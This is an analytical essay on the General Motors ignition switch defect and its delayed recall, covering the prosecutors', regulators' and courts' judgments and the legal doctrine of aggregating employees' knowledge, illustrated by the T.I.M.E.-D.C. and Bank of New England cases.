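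On 29 April 2013 the lawyer questioned the switch engineer under oath and showed him X-ray photographs of two switches. The switch from the woman's car had a much shorter plunger than the switch from a later Cobalt. The engineer still denied knowing of any change that would explain the difference.

The next day he collected some switches, took them apart and saw the difference. He has acknowledged that he then knew he must have been responsible for the change. He says he recalls telling his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to let the legal department handle it. His behaviour that day is hard to interpret. If he had remembered ordering the change, he wouldn't have needed to open a switch to learn of it, though he might have wanted to see how strong the evidence against him was. Valukas was sure that the engineer had known in 2006 what he was approving, but the engineer may have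 forgotten it by the time he opened the switches seven years later.

His denial does not fully explain the company's delay, though Fortune (2014) called his alleged deception perhaps the most important reason for it. The denial misled the investigators only about why the newer switches were stronger. The tests of May 2012 had already shown which cars had weak switches, and the company could have recalled those cars without knowing why the others were better. Nor does the denial explain the nine months between the deposition and the decision to recall.

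### What the lawyers did

General Motors' lawyers did more than anyone else to start the investigation, but they later helped to stall it, partly because they normally closed cases one at a time. In early 2011 they learned why the airbags had failed in the Tennessee crash. The company then faced possible punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, and it settled three months later. The settlement ended the family's claim without requiring anyone to find out why the ignition was off.

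Senator Claire McCaskill, who chaired a hearing on the case, called this approach "whack-a-mole", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). Valukas found that the legal staff was too slow to share details of settlements in cases where airbags failed, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports. Some employees told him that they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Whether or not the lawyers had asked for this, the lack of notes left less information for other groups to find and less evidence of who knew what.

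Gardner Web's *Senator Lambasts "Stunning" Failure of GM Legal Staff* reports four warnings about punitive damages between October 2010 and April 2013, which GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin, acknowledged not relaying to the board. Millikin testified that he first learned of the defect in February 2014. If so, his staff must not have passed the warnings on to him. He has since ordered his staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before it is settled or goes to trial, so he can check for open engineering questions.

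In late July 2012 the company's lawyers met to discuss a report by the expert in the Virginia case, who blamed the switch and cited the 2007 Indiana University study. A newly hired lawyer asked why General Motors hadn't recalled the Cobalt. The others said the engineers were still looking for a solution. The new lawyer got the "vibe" that the lawyers had "done everything we can do", according to the Valukas report, as quoted in ACC Docket. The answer was true but didn't address the question, because the law did not let a manufacturer wait for a solution before reporting a safety defect.

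The article in ACC Docket defends the lawyers against hindsight. In its hypothetical example, yearly claims over the switch rise from 3 to 12, while claims over other parts also fluctuate and some exceed 40 a year. It argues that probably only a statistician would have noticed the switch. It adds that in-house lawyers learn to discount warnings of punitive damages because outside lawyers give them so often. This is a fair defence of what the lawyers did before 2011. It is much weaker for 2012, because once a colleague had told the safety lawyer the probable cause, he no longer had to spot a trend in the claims. The article also concedes that lawyers must sometimes drive the process or find someone who will. The safety lawyer did find a vice president, but the matter still did not enter the recall process.

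The safety lawyer also contributed to the delay in 2013. A few days after the deposition, he approved the hiring of an outside expert, in connection with the Georgia lawsuit, to explain why only some cars had the problem. Product Investigations had asked for such an expert, so the request was not a stalling tactic. But the investigator understood that he should pause his own work until the expert finished, and neither he nor the investigations manager met with the expert until the company had settled the lawsuit.

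On 22 June, during this pause, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt left the road and hit trees. The driver's airbag did not inflate, and the car had recorded its ignition as being in the Accessory position.

By July the expert had confirmed what the X-ray photographs had shown in April. The company's outside lawyers advised it to settle, warning that the plaintiffs could argue convincingly that General Motors "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". The company paid $5 million at the end of August. The investigators still waited for documents until late October, when the supplier sent proof that the switch engineer had ordered the change in 2006. General Motors then scheduled the matter for the weekly review on 5 November 2013.

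### What General Motors told the regulator

Meanwhile, General Motors was assuring NHTSA that it handled safety defects quickly. On 22 October 2012, five months after the second round of salvage-yard tests, the safety director and others described the recall process to agency officials in Washington as a "common global process" with "standard work templates". People who attended this and similar meetings got the impression that the process was uniform and prompt.

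The head of NHTSA's defects office did not know about the switch, but on 23 July 2013, the day after the outside lawyers' warning, he emailed the safety director to complain that General Motors was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act", including on airbag failures. When the agency and the company met two days later, NHTSA agreed that General Motors seemed to have a rigorous process, but worried that the company tended to focus on proving that a problem was not a safety defect.

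The company replied with figures on 7 November, two days after the switch entered the recall process. Its slides divided the time before a recall into stages and gave the average length of each, but did not mention the switch.

| Stage | Company average, 2012 | Ignition switch |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation before formal entry | 33 days | About 804 days |
| Formal entry to recall decision | 13 days | 87 days |

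The switch took about 24 times as long as the average in the first stage and nearly seven times as long in the second. Some defects are harder to trace than others, but 532 of the 804 days came after the tests of 22 May 2012 had confirmed the low torque. The average may have been accurate. It was presumably based on recalls the company had carried out, so a defect that had gone years without a recall would not have raised it.

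Postponements took up most of the remaining 87 days. The three vice presidents who decided on recalls normally met every week. Staff first planned to present the switch problem to them on 18 November, then postponed it to 3 December because the issue was complex, and then to 17 December. The director who ran the recall process worried about announcing a defect that the company could not yet repair, and told one of the vice presidents that "we aren't ready for a decision". Friedman says that someone at General Motors asked what the rush was. The vice presidents met on 17 December and ordered more study, although by then everyone involved understood that a recall was inevitable.

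Her concern had some merit, since owners who hear that their car is dangerous want someone to fix it. But drivers could have protected themselves in the meantime by taking everything but the car key off their key rings, as the company had advised in 2005.

The vice presidents voted for a recall on 31 January 2014, and General Motors announced it on 7 February. The recall covered about 700,000 vehicles but left out the Ion, which had the same switch. Some staff believed the Ion was less dangerous because its electronics and switch position were different. Others blamed the investigator for a mistake in collecting data on Ion crashes, and Insurance Journal reports that he had missed fatality reports. This looks more like poor work than concealment, though the company's engineers had measured Ion switches in May 2012. The company added the Ion and several other models on 25 February, after the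 press criticized the first recall as too narrow.

### Why "offline" matters

General Motors staff dealt with the switch in what they called "offline" meetings, outside the normal recall process. The attendees and purpose of these meetings are evidence of more than fragmented knowledge. The word "offline" is weak evidence by itself because it is common in offices.

The people at the meetings already knew the cause. One of the executives who oversaw the meetings from 2012 to 2013 has said they were held to choose the best remedy and settle exactly which cars to recall. Some staff wanted an affordable repair that would appeal to customers, enough parts in stock, and a complete explanation for NHTSA and the public. General Motors admitted that staff had delayed the recall until the company could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem, and had taken active steps to keep it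 outside the normal process.

Staying outside the process also affected the legal deadline. A manufacturer had five working days to tell NHTSA about a defect after determining that it was related to safety. This determination was the reporting trigger, and under the company's rules only the three vice presidents could make it. NHTSA understood that no employee could report a defect without their decision. So as long as the switch stayed off their agenda, staff could argue that the five days had not begun. The company later admitted that it had missed the deadline by about 20 months, which dates its knowledge from the spring of 2012, when its staff understood the danger. The safety director and the safety lawyer had said they were worried about how the "timeline" would look to NHTSA.

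Valukas disagreed that this was a cover-up. *Opening Statement of the Honorable Tim Murphy* (Murphy, 2014) summarized Valukas's finding for a House subcommittee as incompetence without a conspiracy. Incompetence explains a good deal, including the months the investigator wasted and the failure to open two switches, but it explains the safety director's conduct less well. The safety director had heard the electrical engineer name the cause in May 2012. In October, the director helped assure NHTSA that suspected defects promptly entered a formal process, although this one had not. One person therefore knew both what the company was telling its regulator and the facts that made it misleading.

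Still, these people expected a recall and were not trying to hide the defect permanently. In October 2013 the investigator was asking what new switches would cost. They concealed the defect while they prepared for the recall, and drivers went on using the cars without a warning.

From the spring of 2012 to the spring of 2013, General Motors dealers sold about 800 used cars with the weak switch under a programme in which the company certified that the ignition system had passed inspection. Nobody had told the dealers about the defect. Like the employee who signs a false certificate in good faith, the people who vouched for these cars did not know about it, although the safety director and the safety lawyer did.

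## How prosecutors, regulators, courts and critics judged General Motors

General Motors signed its deferred prosecution agreement on 16 September 2015. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged the company with scheming to conceal material facts from a regulator and with wire fraud. The concealment charge came under the statute that also makes it a crime to lie to a government agency. Prosecutors charged wire fraud because the company had assured people online that its certified used cars were safe.

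The agreement deferred prosecution for three years. The company had to forfeit $900 million, accept an independent monitor and stand by the agreement's Statement of Facts. If one of its lawyers or employees publicly contradicted the statement, the company had two business days after a warning to disown the remark. The agreement protected only General Motors and its subsidiaries, so prosecutors could still charge individuals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* praised the company for investigating itself quickly, handing over "unvarnished facts" and dismissing wrongdoers.

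The $900 million legally represented the proceeds of the wire fraud, but it looks more like a negotiated fine. Dealers had sold only about 800 of the certified used cars, so the sum came to more than $1.1 million a car, and General Motors had profited from those sales only indirectly. The agreement also treated the sum as a penalty for tax purposes. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company*, buyers of those cars could apply for compensation, but only for financial losses.

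General Motors admitted to slightly less than prosecutors charged. It admitted failing to disclose the defect and misleading consumers. Prosecutors used the word "conceal" in the charges, which the company allowed them to file but did not plead guilty to.

### Why the charges began in 2012

The charges cover the period from spring 2012 to February 2014. They begin when, according to the Statement of Facts, "certain GM personnel" knew that the switch could disable the airbags. Prosecutors therefore needed only ordinary imputation and did not have to combine what different employees knew. The safety director knew about the defect and had helped give NHTSA a misleading description of the recall process, so his knowledge and purpose could count as the company's.

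Prosecutors would have found it much harder to charge General Motors over the earlier years. To accuse the company of hiding the airbag danger in 2005, they would have had to combine what some employees knew about the airbags with what others knew about the key. They would then have had to show that somebody wilfully hid a danger that no single employee is known to have understood.

The company's bankruptcy was a further obstacle. The General Motors that signed the agreement was a new company, which the US Treasury had set up to buy most of the old one's assets in July 2009. The US Department of Justice accepted a footnote in which the new company admitted facts about its predecessor but denied any implication that the old company's knowledge could be imputed to it. The approval of the switch, the 2005 press statement and the Wisconsin police report all predate the sale. Some people, including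 the engineer in charge of the switch, worked for both companies and brought their knowledge with them. But imputation links an employee to a particular employer, so a new employer can argue that it knew nothing.

The sale also affected crash victims and car owners. A bankruptcy judge had ruled that the new company was not responsible for cars its predecessor had made, and drivers were trying to overturn that ruling in March 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *Investors Press Liability Case Against GM Directors Over Faulty Ignitions* (2015).

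The charges cover the period that the law could deal with most easily, but their start date excludes most of the known deaths. General Motors had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, and the Statement of Facts places the fifteenth after the spring of 2012. This implies that the other 14 people died earlier, before anyone at the company is known to have connected the slipping key with the airbags.

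### A duty that belonged to no employee

General Motors and the prosecutors agreed in footnotes on two legal points about the duty to report a defect within five working days.

Congress had set no criminal penalty for missing the deadline, even for an egregious failure to report a known defect. Prosecutors therefore had to find another crime, and they used the deadline to help establish that the company had hidden something it was legally required to disclose. For the wire fraud charge, they also relied on the company's June 2005 statement that the stalling was not a safety issue. The employees behind that statement may have believed it, but on the prosecutors' theory the company had a duty to tell customers the truth once its staff knew better. An honest mistake made while knowledge was fragmented could therefore become part of a fraud if the company left it uncorrected after somebody connected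 the facts.

The duty to report also belonged to the company, not to individual employees. An employee accused of keeping quiet about the switch could answer that he had no legal duty to tell NHTSA, and no authority to do so until three vice presidents had voted. This may have made it harder to charge individuals, although the lead prosecutor gave a different reason, that intent was difficult to prove. The defence would have been weaker for anyone who had personally misled NHTSA in a presentation.

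If the five days began only with that vote, General Motors met the deadline exactly, because the vice presidents voted on Friday 31 January 2014 and the company told NHTSA the following Friday. The prosecutors counted from the spring of 2012. General Motors gave up the argument when it admitted it was late, so no court had to decide between the two readings. The prosecutors' reading seems better, because under the other one a company could extend its deadline by postponing a meeting.

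### What NHTSA punished and what it had missed

NHTSA settled with General Motors more than a year before the prosecutors did. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), General Motors admitted breaking the law by reporting the defect late and agreed to pay $35 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *General Motors agrees to pay maximum $35 million penalty* described this as the largest civil penalty from an NHTSA recall investigation.

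It was also the most the law allowed, because Congress had capped the penalty for a related series of violations. Each vehicle counted as a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $7,000. Without the cap, the total for the roughly 2.19 million vehicles in the US recall could have exceeded $15 billion. General Motors paid about $16 per vehicle. The company also had to pay $7,000 a day from 4 April 2014 for failing to answer the agency's questions on time.

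The order addressed the excuse for the final delay. General Motors promised not to postpone a recall meeting just because it had not yet found the precise cause of a defect or a remedy. Most of the order's obligations lasted three years, but this one had no end date.

The company also had to disavow parts of its 2008 advice on writing. The presentation gave "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of a comment that did not help to identify or solve problems. An earlier slide listed recurring reasons for recalls, including "Incomplete follow through on identified issues". Someone at General Motors had therefore described one of the company's main weaknesses six years before the ignition switch recall, in a presentation that also discouraged words that might have prompted employees to follow up.

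When Friedman announced the penalty as acting head of NHTSA, he said that General Motors' engineers, investigators and lawyers had all known about the defect, but he did not mention what his own agency had known. By 2012 all three groups at General Motors did know about the defect, though they had learned different facts about it at different times.

NHTSA appears to have had some of the most important evidence since 2007. Clarence Ditlow, director of the Center for Auto Safety, described the agency's records in a June 2014 letter to Valukas. Carmakers must send NHTSA brief summaries of deaths that may involve a defect. Between 2004 and 2007, according to Ditlow, General Motors sent 19 summaries about the recalled models that listed components likely to be associated with the switch. The agency asked for more information about 17 of them, and General Motors sent the underlying records.

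One of the 17 was the Wisconsin crash. NHTSA asked about it on 4 May 2007, and the head of Product Investigations replied on 11 June. Valukas also found that General Motors gave the agency the police report that year, although Ditlow disputes his account of how. If NHTSA did receive the report, it had a document stating that the key's position had kept the airbags from inflating. It was already questioning General Motors about airbag failures that spring, so it could have made the connection about five years before the company's engineers did.

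The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who co-founded the Center for Auto Safety, wrote in Time (2014) that the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, had known about the defect for years. "Known" is as ambiguous here as it is for General Motors. Ditlow counted 2,039 death and injury reports that the company filed on the recalled models, but someone at the agency still had to notice one sentence in one police report. NHTSA's knowledge looks fragmented rather than concealed. But finding patterns in crash reports was part of the agency's job, so it had less excuse than most organizations.

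General Motors made NHTSA's work harder by keeping the word "stall" out of the service bulletin. NHTSA may have had the police report, but this doesn't undermine the charge that the company concealed the defect from 2012. The report gave an officer's explanation for one crash, whereas General Motors knew roughly which cars were dangerous from the tests of May 2012.

### The accountants and the directors

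General Motors' accountants were among the last to hear about the switch. Accounting rules require a company to record the cost of a recall once the recall is probable and its cost can be estimated. If a recall is only reasonably possible, meaning its chance is more than slight but less than likely, the company may still have to tell investors about it. The accountants who handled recalls relied on an "Emerging Issues List", and staff added a problem to the list only when it reached the recall committees. By then the company generally considered a recall probable, so the accountants had little chance to assess recalls that were only reasonably possible.

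The switch was not on the list in 2012 or for most of 2013. The accountants learned of the likely recall in November 2013, at least 18 months after other employees had understood the danger, according to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. In December they set aside about $41 million for the recall. The SEC fined General Motors $1 million for inadequate accounting controls.

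A company must maintain a system that gives its accountants the information they need, and it can break this rule even if every employee is honest. The SEC therefore didn't have to prove that anyone had deceived the accountants or investors, and its case dealt most directly with fragmented knowledge. But GM's accountants lacked information partly because of concealment, since staff had kept the switch out of the process that fed the list.

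General Motors neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, and stressed in *GM Resolves SEC Ignition Switch Investigation* (2017) that the settlement did not call any of its financial statements into question. That seems fair for the $41 million, which after tax was less than 0.7 percent of the company's 2013 net income. The consequences were much more expensive. Potter Anderson's *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litig* mentions a $1.5 billion charge against earnings in the first half of 2014, when General Motors recalled about 13 million vehicles over ignition switches.

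Investors had already tried to hold the directors responsible by suing them on the company's behalf in Delaware, where General Motors is incorporated. According to *Delaware High Court Reviews Claims Against GM Directors* (2016), they argued that the directors had negligently relied on a reporting system that failed to alert them to the switch for five years.

Judge Sam Glasscock dismissed the investors' lawsuit against GM's directors in June 2015. He found no "red flags that the board consciously ignored", according to Insurance Journal's *GM Directors Off the Hook; Court Nixes Investors' Lawsuit Over Ignition Switch* (2015). A red flag here is a warning to the board about a specific problem. The law firm Morris James explains in *Court Of Chancery Explores Risk Management Duties* that a generally weak system for managing risk is not enough to make directors liable. The Delaware Supreme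 Court upheld the dismissal in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation* (2016), one day after hearing arguments, and adopted Glasscock's reasons.

The ruling fits what is known about the board. The general counsel had not passed on the warnings about punitive damages, so the directors could not have consciously ignored them. But a rule against consciously ignoring warnings gives directors little legal reason to make sure that bad news reaches them. Investors would have a stronger case if they could show that directors had arranged not to hear it, but Glasscock found no evidence of bad faith.

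### Why the death counts differ

Reports about the switch give different numbers of deaths. *GM fined $35 million for ignition switch defects* (Barajas, 2014) gave 13 when NHTSA announced its penalty. The agreement with prosecutors gave 15. The lawyer who ran General Motors' compensation fund for victims gave 124, according to Accounting Today's *GM to pay $1 million to settle accounting charges*.

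| Deaths | Date of count | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | May 2014 | Deaths linked to the switch at the time of the NHTSA penalty |
| 15 | September 2015 | Deaths that General Motors acknowledged in crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to the failure of the front airbags |
| 124 | August 2015 | Deaths blamed on the switch, according to the lawyer who ran the compensation fund |

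The small difference between the first two numbers may only reflect the later date. The third covers far more cases, and the Georgia crash shows one way this can happen. General Motors settled that case, but the death does not fit the description of the 15 because the family blamed the loss of power steering and did not claim that the front airbags should have inflated. A compensation fund may also accept weaker evidence than a company would require before acknowledging a death to prosecutors.

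Even the lowest counts of deaths caused by the defect are uncertain. When prosecutors announced the charges, they attributed the 15 deaths to the switch without qualification, but General Motors had admitted only that the defective switch "may have caused or contributed to" the airbag failures. The crash data from Ions could not show whether the switch was involved.

### Was there a cover-up?

Valukas blamed a lack of urgency among General Motors' engineers and lawyers but found no conspiracy to conceal facts, according to Carrier Management (2015). The chief executive, Mary Barra, described a "pattern of incompetence and neglect". Nader called the affair a "13-year institutional cover-up". Ditlow told Valukas that his report must have been designed to avoid criminal prosecution.

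The prosecutors partly disagreed with all of them. They praised the internal investigation but charged the company with the kind of concealment that Valukas had not found. They alleged that this concealment had lasted less than two years, not 13. Ditlow had reason to be suspicious, since Valukas later signed the agreement as one of General Motors' lawyers, but the report did not prevent charges.

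The evidence for a 13-year cover-up is weakest at the start of that period. The engineer who approved the switch in 2002 knew that it had failed its tests, and he may have kept this from colleagues. Nobody is known to have understood then that the weak switch would disable the airbags, so nobody could have been hiding that danger.

Ditlow's best evidence concerns an earlier recall for stalling, which he complains Valukas left out of his report. In May 2004 a General Motors committee decided to recall certain 2002 Oldsmobile Bravadas and GMC Envoys because an electrical fault could make them stall. NHTSA had been investigating since January 2003, and that month it had shown the company a survey in which all 76 owners called stalling a safety hazard. The company opened its first inquiry into the Cobalt less than six months after the recall decision.

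The omission matters because Valukas described a company whose engineers sincerely believed that stalls were not a safety problem. After May 2004, senior people at General Motors at least knew that NHTSA could disagree strongly enough to press for a recall. But the recall doesn't prove that the Cobalt engineers were insincere, because the company gave in only after a long dispute, and a damaged Bravada might also fail to restart after stalling. General Motors told the public in 2005 that a bump to the key could cut a Cobalt's engine, so it was not hiding the stalls, although the missing word in the bulletin shows that at least one manager wanted NHTSA to pay less attention to them.

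For 2007 to 2011, the evidence mostly supports Valukas's finding. If General Motors sent the Wisconsin police report to NHTSA, its regulator, it did not withhold the most revealing document of that period. Two pieces of evidence make the finding less secure. Friedman said a supplier's 2009 report included a diagram making clear that the airbags would not work unless the key was in Run. General Motors admitted only that the supplier gave the key's position as one of two possible explanations for a particular crash. If Friedman is right, an investigator, a lawyer and an engineer all had good reason to ask why keys were leaving Run, and their failure to find out is harder to excuse.

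The other is the June 2007 reply to NHTSA about the Wisconsin crash. Ditlow found no sign in the Valukas report that anyone had asked the head of Product Investigations whether she had read the crash records her office sent. She may never have looked at them. If she had read them and recognized the link to the switch, someone at GM would have first known both facts in 2007 instead of 2012.

The prosecutors' account is the most convincing for the period after the spring of 2012. They alleged that engineers and executives kept the matter "offline" because they feared for the business. Valukas could be right that nobody conspired to hide the defect forever, even if several people deliberately kept the regulator from learning what they knew.

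Nader went further and accused General Motors of an "institutional cover-up." He argued that its "evasive, uncommunicative committee structures" and its failure to pass information to top managers amounted to one when "taken together." Valukas had looked at the same committees and seen an organization in which nobody made decisions. Nader's conclusion would hold even if no individual had meant to hide anything, so it comes close to a claim of collective intent. It may be a reasonable moral judgment of General Motors, but most courts would still ask which employee had the guilty purpose.

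## Bank of New England and the rule that employees' knowledge can be added together

American courts have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge than their intentions. Several of the early cases involved trucking companies, which divide safety and record-keeping duties among many people. The law in *Inland Freight Lines* (1951), as Judge Bratton described it, made it a misdemeanor for a carrier to knowingly and wilfully keep false records. A large carrier could plausibly argue that no single employee had seen enough of the records to know they were false.

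Later courts quoted the passage from Judge Dalton (1974) in *United States v. T.I.M.E.-D.C., Inc*. T.I.M.E.-D.C. was a trucking company with 56 terminals, and federal rules forbade it to "require or permit" anyone to drive while too ill to do so safely. In 1972, absenteeism was costing the company money at Winchester, Virginia, where it based more than 170 drivers. Around the start of September, it began sending an "unexcused absence" letter to any driver who called in sick. The company said it would cancel the letter if the driver produced a doctor's note, but it posted no notice of this and relied on word of mouth.

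On 8 September the wife of a driver named Nail told the dispatcher that her husband had hurt his back. Within an hour Nail phoned to ask about the letter, said he had served too long to receive another one, and asked for his run back. He drove to Baltimore and home. On 21 October the wife of another driver, Brown, told the same dispatcher that her husband had an ear infection. Brown also phoned back and asked to work. He got 110 miles towards Knoxville before he vomited and had to stop. The dispatcher testified that he had explained about the doctor's note both times, but Mrs Brown and the Nails disputed this.

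Dalton found the company guilty over Brown but not over Nail. The dispatcher had heard that each man was ill, so establishing that did not require combining what different employees knew. It was harder to tell why a sick driver had changed his mind, since he might have recovered or might only be afraid of the letter. In October the drivers' union filed a grievance about the letters, from which the company learned how worried its drivers were. Together with the dispatcher's knowledge of Brown's ear, this gave the company reason to doubt that Brown was fit to drive. There had been no grievance in September, so even the combined knowledge of everyone at the company did not give it enough reason to doubt that Nail was fit.

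The company argued that it could not know a driver was unfit without something like a medical certificate or an unqualified statement from the driver. Dalton replied that the company could have found out if it had been realistic about the effect of its own policy. He read the earlier trucking cases the same way: they treated a company as knowing of a violation it could have detected. This is closer to constructive knowledge than actual knowledge, so the doctrine mixed the two from early on.

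He also had to find that the company had acted wilfully. For a regulatory offence of this kind, he required only plain indifference to the rule, not an evil purpose, and he found that indifference in the company's "hands-off" attitude. The penalty was $100, the legal minimum.

### Thirty-one withdrawals

James McDonough withdrew large sums of cash several times a month from the Prudential branch of the Bank of New England, in Boston. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in a single bundle. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

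Time covered the indictment that October in *My, What a Friendly Customer*, which called McDonough a convicted loan shark and bookie and put his unreported withdrawals at $817,200. The authorities said he had given a head teller four envelopes containing $100 each and had brought so much wine at Christmas that employees handed it out from a cart.

Prosecutors charged McDonough, the bank and two of its former head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. The trial judge threw out the conspiracy charge and five counts where McDonough had taken cashier's checks instead of cash. The jury then acquitted all three individuals and convicted the bank on the remaining 31 counts.

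Each count was a felony, because the law increased the penalty for wilful failures that formed part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The maximum fine was $500,000 a count, or $15.5 million in all. The bank's fine was far below the maximum, according to Bownes (1987), who wrote for the appeals court in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* Zagaris (1988) reported in *Bank of New England Fined for Violations of Bank Secrecy Act* that the bank also paid the Treasury a civil penalty of $31,000. That comes to $1,000 for each missing report.

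On appeal the bank argued that the rules did not clearly require it to treat several small checks as one transaction. Bownes had "no trouble" rejecting this, because the rules defined a transaction by the cash that changed hands, and McDonough had received more than $10,000 from one teller each time.

### Employees A, B and C

The trial judge had given the jury two ways to find that the bank knew about its duty to report. The first was ordinary imputation, under which the bank knew that withdrawals like McDonough's were reportable if any employee had learned this on the job. The second was to add up what different employees knew. She told the jury that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

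In this example A, B and C each know part of a legal rule, and the instruction doesn't mention what any of them knew about McDonough. A might know that the bank must report cash transactions above $10,000, B that withdrawals count, and C that several checks cashed together make one transaction. Under the instruction, the bank would know that McDonough's withdrawals needed a report even though none of the three employees would.

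The bank objected that a jury could now convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Bownes answered that companies divide their duties into small components, and that a company's knowledge of an operation is the sum of what its employees know about the components. He quoted Dalton's statement that a company cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee had gathered and understood all the information. Since the bank was compartmentalized like any large company, he thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary". If employees' knowledge could not be added together, the companies that divided their work most finely would be the hardest to convict.

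To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it knew of its duty and wilfully broke the law. The trial judge again gave jurors two ways to find wilfulness. They could decide that one employee had wilfully failed to file, or that the bank as a whole had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. She told them to assess indifference by looking at how the bank informed its staff about the law, checked that they complied, and responded to warnings.

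Prosecutors had evidence for both. Simona Wong, a former teller, testified that she had learned from Murphy that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable, and that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other staff speculated that McDonough was a bookie and suspected he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the law. On 7 August 1984 law enforcement officers told the bank that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank did not report the 31 July withdrawal on time, although it still had about a week to do so.

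Bownes upheld the verdict on wilfulness, but he read the evidence in the prosecution's favour and asked only whether a reasonable jury could have reached that verdict. He also agreed that indifference could establish wilfulness, because the Supreme Court had accepted a similar definition of the term for federal regulatory laws.

### Whether the verdict needed the rule

The best-known decision on collective knowledge was a poor example of fragmented knowledge. According to Bownes's opinion, one teller took all of McDonough's checks and handed over all the cash, and both head tellers, who shared responsibility for filing the reports, knew about the withdrawals and the bank's filing obligations. In May 1983, the month of the first charged withdrawal, branch managers and head tellers were told in a memo to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. An auditor had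 discussed the same point with Orlandella and Murphy. Ordinary imputation would therefore have been enough to attribute the required knowledge to the bank. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* contradicts the opinion by describing McDonough as using a different teller for each transaction, so that none of them became aware of the total.

The same appeals court had seen a better example two years earlier, in *Anzalone*. A customer bought three checks for $8,500 each on a single day, from three tellers at two branches of another bank, and nine more on nine later days. The court reversed his conviction for helping the bank avoid its duty to report, holding that the bank had committed no crime because it did not know he was structuring his purchases. If the tellers' knowledge had been added together, the bank would have known about all three of the first day's checks. But prosecutors had grouped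 that day with the others, and the court never decided whether those three purchases were reportable on their own.

In a 1997 article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued for reading *Bank of New England* narrowly. As Elliott recounts it, they called the broadest version of the doctrine "a frightening bedtime story" that could easily cover innocent conduct. They pointed out that the tellers may well have known they were breaking the law, and argued that the courts in this case and its predecessors had, without saying so, required wilful blindness before employees' knowledge could be added together. On their reading, the doctrine would not apply to a company that had merely failed to put together what its employees knew.

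Elliott doubts that a whole company can be wilfully blind. He also replies that the instruction is useful for a different purpose, because he thinks it helped to show that the bank had the information it needed to obey the law but that its managers had built a reporting system too crude to use it. This account fits the bank badly, since its written procedures did tell staff to add up a customer's transactions. Some employees seem to have ignored those procedures for a generous customer, and a more sophisticated system might not have stopped them.

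A stronger reply is that the jury acquitted the head tellers. If jurors did not believe that Murphy had acted wilfully, they may have convicted the bank by a route that did not depend on her. Even so, they would hardly have needed to combine anyone's knowledge, because the head tellers faced charges of aiding and abetting, and a jury can believe that someone knew the rules while doubting that she meant to break them. The instruction on indifference probably mattered more. It let the jury find a guilty state of mind in the bank without finding it in any employee, which comes close to collective intent, although Bownes did not call it that.

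Michael Tigar, a law professor who had also defended companies, objected to both instructions in *It Does the Crime But Not the Time* (Tigar, 1990). He had little objection to the trucking case, which involved a minor offence and a simple question of fact, whether a driver was sick. He thought it reasonable to make a company share that information among the people who put trucks on the road. But he thought a felony that requires intent to violate a known legal duty was quite different. Each part of such a duty may be innocent on its own, so dividing the knowledge among more people makes it less certain that any of them felt they were doing wrong. He accepted that indifference may help a jury infer intent, but not that it can replace intent. He also suspected that the bank's managers honestly, if questionably, believed that withdrawals by several checks were exempt.

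Tigar added that punishing companies for scattered knowledge would deter nobody, because no employee would know enough to take precautions. This is the weakest part of his argument. Even without knowing what the important facts are, a manager can foresee that they will end up in different departments and can arrange for someone to compare them. General Motors did this when it put engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle on the same committee. The threat of punishment might have given the committee a reason to do its job better.

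Tigar reports that John Villa, who wrote a treatise on banking crimes, criticized the ruling for weakening the requirement of a guilty mind, while three other writers wanted to extend it to defence contractors accused of defective pricing. Diamantis thinks adding up knowledge only makes the existing problems of respondeat superior worse. Later courts limited the doctrine, notably in cases against Science Applications International and Pacific Gas and Electric.

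### Adding up what General Motors knew

The instruction would count only what General Motors employees knew through their jobs. It would exclude what was known by the journalists who stalled Cobalts, the Wisconsin police officer and the Indiana University researchers. It might also exclude the unread police report in the company's files, although under the trucking cases a record that the company could have checked might be enough.

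By 2001 certain employees knew that turning the key out of Run cut power to the airbag module. By March 2002 the engineer in charge of the switch knew that the key turned with less force than the specification required. Together, these facts do not quite establish a safety defect, because a switch can fall short of its specification and still hold the key in place on the road, and nobody at the company is known to have seen the key slip by that date. Similarly, in the case of Nail, Dalton could not be guilty of knowing something that was missing from its employees' combined knowledge.

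The missing fact came from people who drove the cars. Some employees with early Ions may have supplied it sooner, but the earliest fairly secure date is November 2004, when General Motors opened its first engineering inquiry into the Cobalt. By then, employees between them knew that the key could slip out of Run in a moving car and that the airbags lost power when it did. A more cautious date is June 2005, when the two safety executives took their test drive. On either date, the company would have known of the defect about seven years before spring 2012, when the period covered by the criminal charges begins, and before the deaths in Maryland, Wisconsin and Tennessee.

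The seven-year difference applies to the old General Motors, which prosecutors did not charge. They charged the new company, whose employees' knowledge would have to be added up again from July 2009. Those employees included the investigations manager, who knew how easily the key slipped, and, by early 2011, lawyers and engineers who knew that the airbags depended on the key's position. The rule therefore makes the new company's date of knowledge about a year earlier on firm evidence, and less than three years earlier at most.

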